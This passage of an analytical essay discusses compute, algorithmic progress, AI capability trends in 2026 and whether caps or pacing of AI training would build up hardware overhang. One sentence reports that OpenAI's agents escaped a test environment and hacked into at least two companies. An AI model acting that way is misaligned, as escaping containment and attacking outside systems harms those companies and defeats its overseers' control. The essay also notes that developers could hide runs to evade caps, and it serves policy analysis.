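How much support this evidence gives depends on how strong the effect still is. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods appear about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tested the new methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find them 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain would remain without a larger run.

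Davidson concludes that dependence on scale only slightly inflates the gains that companies measure from one model to the next. That seems reasonable for a single year, but the difference compounds. If the yearly difference stayed the same for ten years, progress with growing training runs would end up about 18 times further ahead than progress without them. The important question for the 2030s, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts it, is whether methods would have improved more slowly without the data centre boom. AI companies hold data that could answer this question, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

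### Experiments and final runs

Finding better methods takes much more computation than using them to train a finished model. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 implies that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on experiments, trial runs and unreleased models for every dollar it spent on final training.

Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic's final runs are also small compared with its total computation. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, this figure includes reinforcement learning. The Grok 4 run took more than five times as much computation as 10²⁶ FLOP, an amount Colossus 2 could perform in about two and a half days.

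At the October rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, such a run would cost at most about $190 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. One run would take about 2 percent of that. At an annual rate, the quarter's spending was about 90 times the total for 2023, and most of the increase must have gone to serving customers and to research.

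Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs may not hold for the whole industry. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly took nearly 10²⁷. Even within Anthropic, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post.

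Kaplan holds that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in capability, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers use many chips to improve their methods, and those methods then reduce the computation the final training run needs. In that case, the size of the largest run is a poor guide to how much hardware an advance needed, because it leaves out the chips used to develop the methods.

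It is hard to tell how much of the recent speed comes from this research computing and how much from AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the question with unusual access to Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. But it also says that most of the evidence it found most informative was redacted by Anthropic.

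Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more computation for them, and that computation speeds up the work too. One of the models he considers is:

speed of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast if only computation quadruples, and about 2.1 times as fast if only labour does. Counting the growth in computation reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main result doesn't depend on them.

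The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running discussion on LessWrong. OpenAI accounted for almost all of the acceleration in 2024, while Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. Anthropic may therefore just have had its own reasoning-model breakthrough a year after OpenAI, which would explain most of the speedup without AI researchers or a larger research budget.

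This explanation fits the public index well, but the index can't show what happened inside the company. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reads the same assessment as evidence that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computation, though he thinks a shortage could appear later. On all of these accounts, more chips help progress, but estimates of how much differ widely.

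### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's latest advances are better evidence for the value of large pretraining runs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most techniques only make use of intelligence that a model has already gained by learning to predict text. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

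GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At the old rate of progress, that improvement would have taken nearly seven years. OpenAI's training runs had grown, but Pachocki also describes an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, so better methods were at least part of the cause. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't say what they will be.

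The record so far only partly supports him. Measures of finished models have not accelerated nearly as much as the loss, and Kaplan's comparisons show large gains with no change in the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress came from better pretraining, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, index scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading closed models.

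METR's time horizons are another measure of the acceleration. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

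Whether this was a surprise depends on which forecast it is compared with. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, a new Claude model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure is far closer to the January forecast, though the change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours, so one noisy result may have prompted too large a revision.

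Measuring AI by time horizon can also create apparent jumps, as all-or-nothing scores did. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had passed that range by March 2025, so this effect can't explain how fast horizons grew in 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative analysis, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

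Forecasts based on these trends have been too high for some real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Evidently, AI can improve quickly on well-defined tasks while improving much more slowly on messy ones.

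The time horizons don't show whether larger training runs or better methods drove the increase. The Claude models' training runs were small, which suggests that methods and the computation used for research mattered more for those models than the size of any one run. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, and METR measured the longest horizons on tasks of this kind.

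### Mathematics and cryptography

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, while the previous record for a whole year was four. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

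Forecasters had expected progress but not this much. *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extended benchmark trends and predicted that AI would help mathematicians formalize proof sketches by 2030. Earlier forecasts were also too low. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Neither forecaster had thought this likely, though Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, came closer.

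Faster search alone doesn't explain these results. A large blind search might sometimes find a counterexample, but counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao examined one that a researcher had found with Anthropic's Fable. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, he noted that it was extremely quick to check and very unlikely to have come from brute force.

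The most plausible cause is a combination of better pretraining, larger runs and reinforcement learning. Pachocki links OpenAI's results to a better underlying model, which depended on years of experiments. The large stock of hardware probably did contribute to this unforeseen capability, mainly by helping researchers build better models, and no company needed to divert most of the world's chips to mathematics.

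Discovering an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, took even less hardware. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

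At $2.74 an hour, $100,000 would rent about 600 H100s for those 60 hours, a negligible part of the more than 40 million H100-equivalents now running. The expert reviewers had missed the weakness, but hardly anyone makes predictions about a single signature scheme, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. A more capable model, Mythos, made the attack possible. Its training may have been one of Anthropic's larger runs, so the computation that mattered could have been done months earlier.

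Spare hardware contributed more directly to the factoring records of September 2026. Breaking an RSA key, a common kind of encryption key, requires splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and the public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that one engineer reached 862 bits using the coding agent Devin, and another reached 896 using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs rather than discovering a new way to factor numbers, and the engineers ran it on idle machines.

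This is a small version of a hardware overhang. The chips were already there and the mathematics was known, so once AI had made the software easy to adapt, a record that had lasted six years was broken twice in 16 days. Cryptographers know roughly how much computation it takes to break each key length, so they could have foreseen that more chips would eventually threaten these keys, even if they didn't expect coding agents to make this happen sooner.

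## Would limits on AI training let unused capacity build up?

A limit on AI training could make a later jump larger. If companies keep buying better chips while a law or an agreement stops them from training larger models, the computing power available for a single training run grows every year, and developers could use several years' growth at once when the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with an imagined five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. After the ban, capabilities might rise quickly until they returned to their old trend. Safety researchers and the public would then have less time to deal with each new level than if progress had been steady.

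Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, but don't limit the number of chips. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 16 times as large (2.5³) when the cap ends. At the recent rate of fivefold a year, the largest training run would have grown 125-fold without the cap. To catch up in a single 100-day run, a developer would need 5 to 6 percent of the chips the world has then. OpenAI had about 11 percent at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could probably find enough, if it could connect them.

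Few of these chips would stand idle in the meantime, because demand for inference is already outgrowing supply. The gap between the training runs developers do and the ones they could do would still grow, but to close it they would have to take chips away from paying customers.

### The case for starting early

In February 2023, Sam Altman used the overhang as an argument for building general AI soon, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He expected shorter timelines to bring a slower takeoff, because less spare hardware would be available to the first such system. Shulman and Sandberg had reasoned the same way in 2010, but Altman made it a company's strategy.

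The strategy works only if the stock of chips grows at the same rate no matter how fast developers push ahead. Lovely objected in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) that Altman was trying to expand the world's supply of chips, which would create the surplus he had warned about. Lovely added in a comment on the LessWrong copy that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Fast progress also enlarges the stock indirectly, because successful products attract investment. The largest data centre companies would hardly have raised their spending so fast if AI had stayed a research curiosity.

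Altman has since become more open to slowing down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Pauses in other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that followed a clear trend, stopped for some outside reason, and then caught up because its most important input had improved in the meantime. It found no good example.

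The land speed record came closest to showing unused capacity build up during a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when factories turned to war work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engines had kept improving in the meantime, and private buyers could get jet engines from about 1958. Jet-powered cars then raised the record very quickly for two years, but it never quite reached the pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. The record also had little economic importance. Even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars, and AI Impacts suspects that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

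Other cases fit less well. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and foreign producers kept working. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though AI Impacts could find no usable figures on production costs. Advocates of nuclear power think looser regulation could cut construction costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now. The capacity of fibre-optic cables did stall and then catch up, but it stalled because one generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. This is a precedent for progress being held up by a missing idea, and is only weak evidence about the effects of a ban.

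A reader of the post proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as an exception. The Washington treaty of 1922 largely stopped the great powers from building battleships, while engineers kept improving aircraft. The treaty system ended in 1936, and the US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The reader argued that aircraft carriers mattered most and that their number grew about eightfold, counting each small carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one.

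The post reports tonnage data that seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. The pattern appeared for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The war is also enough to explain the building, since the United States would have needed a huge fleet even without an earlier treaty. How countries behaved under the limits may be a more useful lesson. American designers got more performance out of the permitted weight, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty. AI developers under a cap could likewise improve their methods, hide their runs or abandon the agreement.

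These cases are weak evidence that AI would behave the same way. In a reply to AI Impacts, one reader argued that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops. AI may depend more on computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. None of the cases had an input that more than doubled every year. The cases are a reason to doubt that developers would return fully to the old trend, but a jump even halfway back to it could be very large.

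AI Impacts also suggests two reasons why catching up is rare. The first is that governments seldom end a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments with recombinant DNA. Guidelines replaced the halt a year later, but research is still more restricted than before the halt. The second reason is that a ban drives away investors and, more slowly, researchers, who may not come back when it ends.

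### How complete the jump would be

The same ban could also slow the growth of the hardware. Record-breaking cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers didn't need them. AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, and AI Impacts therefore expects restrictions on AI to slow progress in chips. How much this matters in the three-year example depends on what companies spend, assuming price-performance improves 30 percent a year when spending is flat:

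| Spending on chips during the limit | Stock after three years | Share of the world's chips needed to catch up in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as now | 16 times as large | 5 to 6% |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 4 times | 20% |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 2.6 times | 33% |

Google owns at least a fifth of the world's chips, but it would have to take most or all of them from its customers and other products for a single run. OpenAI would need nearly twice the share it had at the end of 2025. Weaker demand would therefore make a complete jump much harder. A limit on training alone probably wouldn't reduce spending straight away, because companies would still want chips for inference. Spending could weaken after a year or two if models stopped improving and revenue grew more slowly.

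According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit would cause rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if progress then caught up with where it would have been. The essay considers two extremes. In one, developers rejoin the old curve as soon as they can, which in the example means a 125-fold larger run. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate and stays three years behind permanently, so the largest run grows fivefold in the first year. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two, but nobody knows where.

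The jump would probably be less than complete, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if they did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff, new data and tools for research, and a developer that has paused for three years will have less of each. A ban on releasing models would preserve more of this experience than a ban on training them, because developers could keep learning from models they couldn't release.

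If a limit lasts and nobody can evade it, the size of the possible jump doesn't matter. But evasion gets easier as the world's stock of chips grows. At the end of 2026, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's takes about 0.7 percent of that stock for 100 days. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the same run would take 0.04 percent three years later. Many more organisations could afford that share, and inspectors would find it harder to notice. Enforcement therefore has to keep improving if a limit on training doesn't also restrict chip production.

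### Whether racing uses up the hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, reject the strategy of advancing quickly to keep the amount of spare hardware small. In their online supplement to the book, *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they imagine an AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power. It might still discover better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster AIs could then run on the same hardware. They see a lot of room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

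They also point out that the chips from a finished training run can run many copies of the new model, so racing can't remove the overhang even if every chip is busy. Their main objection is that racing doesn't achieve its purpose. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and they think building more AIs sooner doesn't solve that problem.

There is still a case for having avoided an early pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are much more useful to study, and that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *Cruxes for overhang* similarly argues that extra time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous. If so, the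 worst way to slow down is to pause early and then rush through the dangerous stage. But this argument doesn't justify racing as that stage approaches, since that is when slowing down would help most.

### What the 2026 proposals would restrain

People who want to slow AI now mostly talk about "pacing" it, which means choosing how fast development goes. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes this from a pause, in which developers stop and later resume from a worse position. None of the three best-known proposals would limit how many chips the world makes, although Amodei also supports export controls that keep some chips out of China.

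The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" came first, in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter itself would not limit chips, training, deployment or research, so it has no direct effect on spare capacity. It is about automated AI development, which suggests that any eventual limits would target research.

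Several groups have since proposed ways such tools could shift chips to other uses. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes giving companies incentives to move computation from automated research to other uses, such as inference and new applications, if that research crosses a danger threshold. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes the option of a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computation for inference.

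The most detailed version of such a limit is a cap on the computation used for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a developer that cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computation and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and other kinds of research. Auditors would check the figures.

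Under this cap, developers would use spare capacity for inference, but an overhang would remain because they could switch the chips they control back to research within weeks. If a one-year cap ended suddenly, raising research's share of computation from 19 back to 64 percent would multiply the computation for research by 3.4. A year's growth in chips would multiply it by another 2.5, for a total increase of more than eightfold. Contracts with customers and the loss of revenue would slow the switch.

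Developers could also use the capacity for safety research, which might make the eventual jump less dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among customers, safety research and capability research. In the model, giving more chips to safety research delays new capabilities only if those chips come from capability research rather than from customers. In Gan's baseline, an early burst of safety research using customers' chips lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was smaller to begin with. Those percentages depend on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

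Amodei's November outline would mainly restrict research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve future models. The company could still sell the new model and do research with its older ones, so there would be plenty of use for its chips. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

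*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the resulting delays using a model of AI progress. The last column shows how much the world's stock of chips would grow in the same time if it grew 2.5-fold a year. The final row uses Larsen and Dean's estimate for a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone it delays | Median delay | Growth of the stock |
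|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Less than 1% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 7% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 31 to 46% |
| 15% cap on capability research | AI research rapidly speeding itself up | About 1 year | 150% |

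The waiting periods would therefore add little to the hardware available to a new AI. For the same reason, they would delay AI only slightly, and critics want more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level, and six waits would add only 84 days. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine waits with a cap, because a cap slows research immediately, while waits have more of their effect later.

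Another part of Amodei's outline could have a larger effect on spare capacity. It would let the government block a training run, or a company's internal use of a model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. If the government blocked training for years and then lifted the block all at once, the situation would match the three-year example.

Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal would restrain training most directly. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to AI's abilities and to have safeguards in place before each increase. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The limits would not restrict chips, deployment or research into better methods.

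A limit on perplexity could lead to a larger overhang than a limit on computation. Developers under a computation limit could use each better method as soon as they found it, so models would improve gradually. Under a perplexity limit, they couldn't use better pretraining methods to go past the agreed score, so unused improvements in methods would accumulate along with the hardware. If methods improved threefold a year, three years of improvement would multiply the 125-fold increase in run size by 27, for a total of about 3,400. That is probably too high, because some methods are discovered only through large runs that the limit would prevent.

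Developers would also have other uses for the chips. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that if labs capped only pretraining, they would scale up reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning had already improved the reasoning models of 2024. Under such a cap, chips would go to reinforcement learning and inference, and capabilities would keep rising while pretraining stayed within the limit. Less unused capacity would build up for a sudden jump, but only because the limit had failed to hold capabilities back.

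The size of each increase also matters. If developers raise the limit a little at a time, each can advance by only one small step at once, however many chips it has. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends that limits on computation rise gradually in this way, or that safety tests replace a ceiling that simply expires. The greater danger is that the agreement collapses. If one developer left, its competitors would have a strong reason to follow, and they could all start using their accumulated hardware at once.
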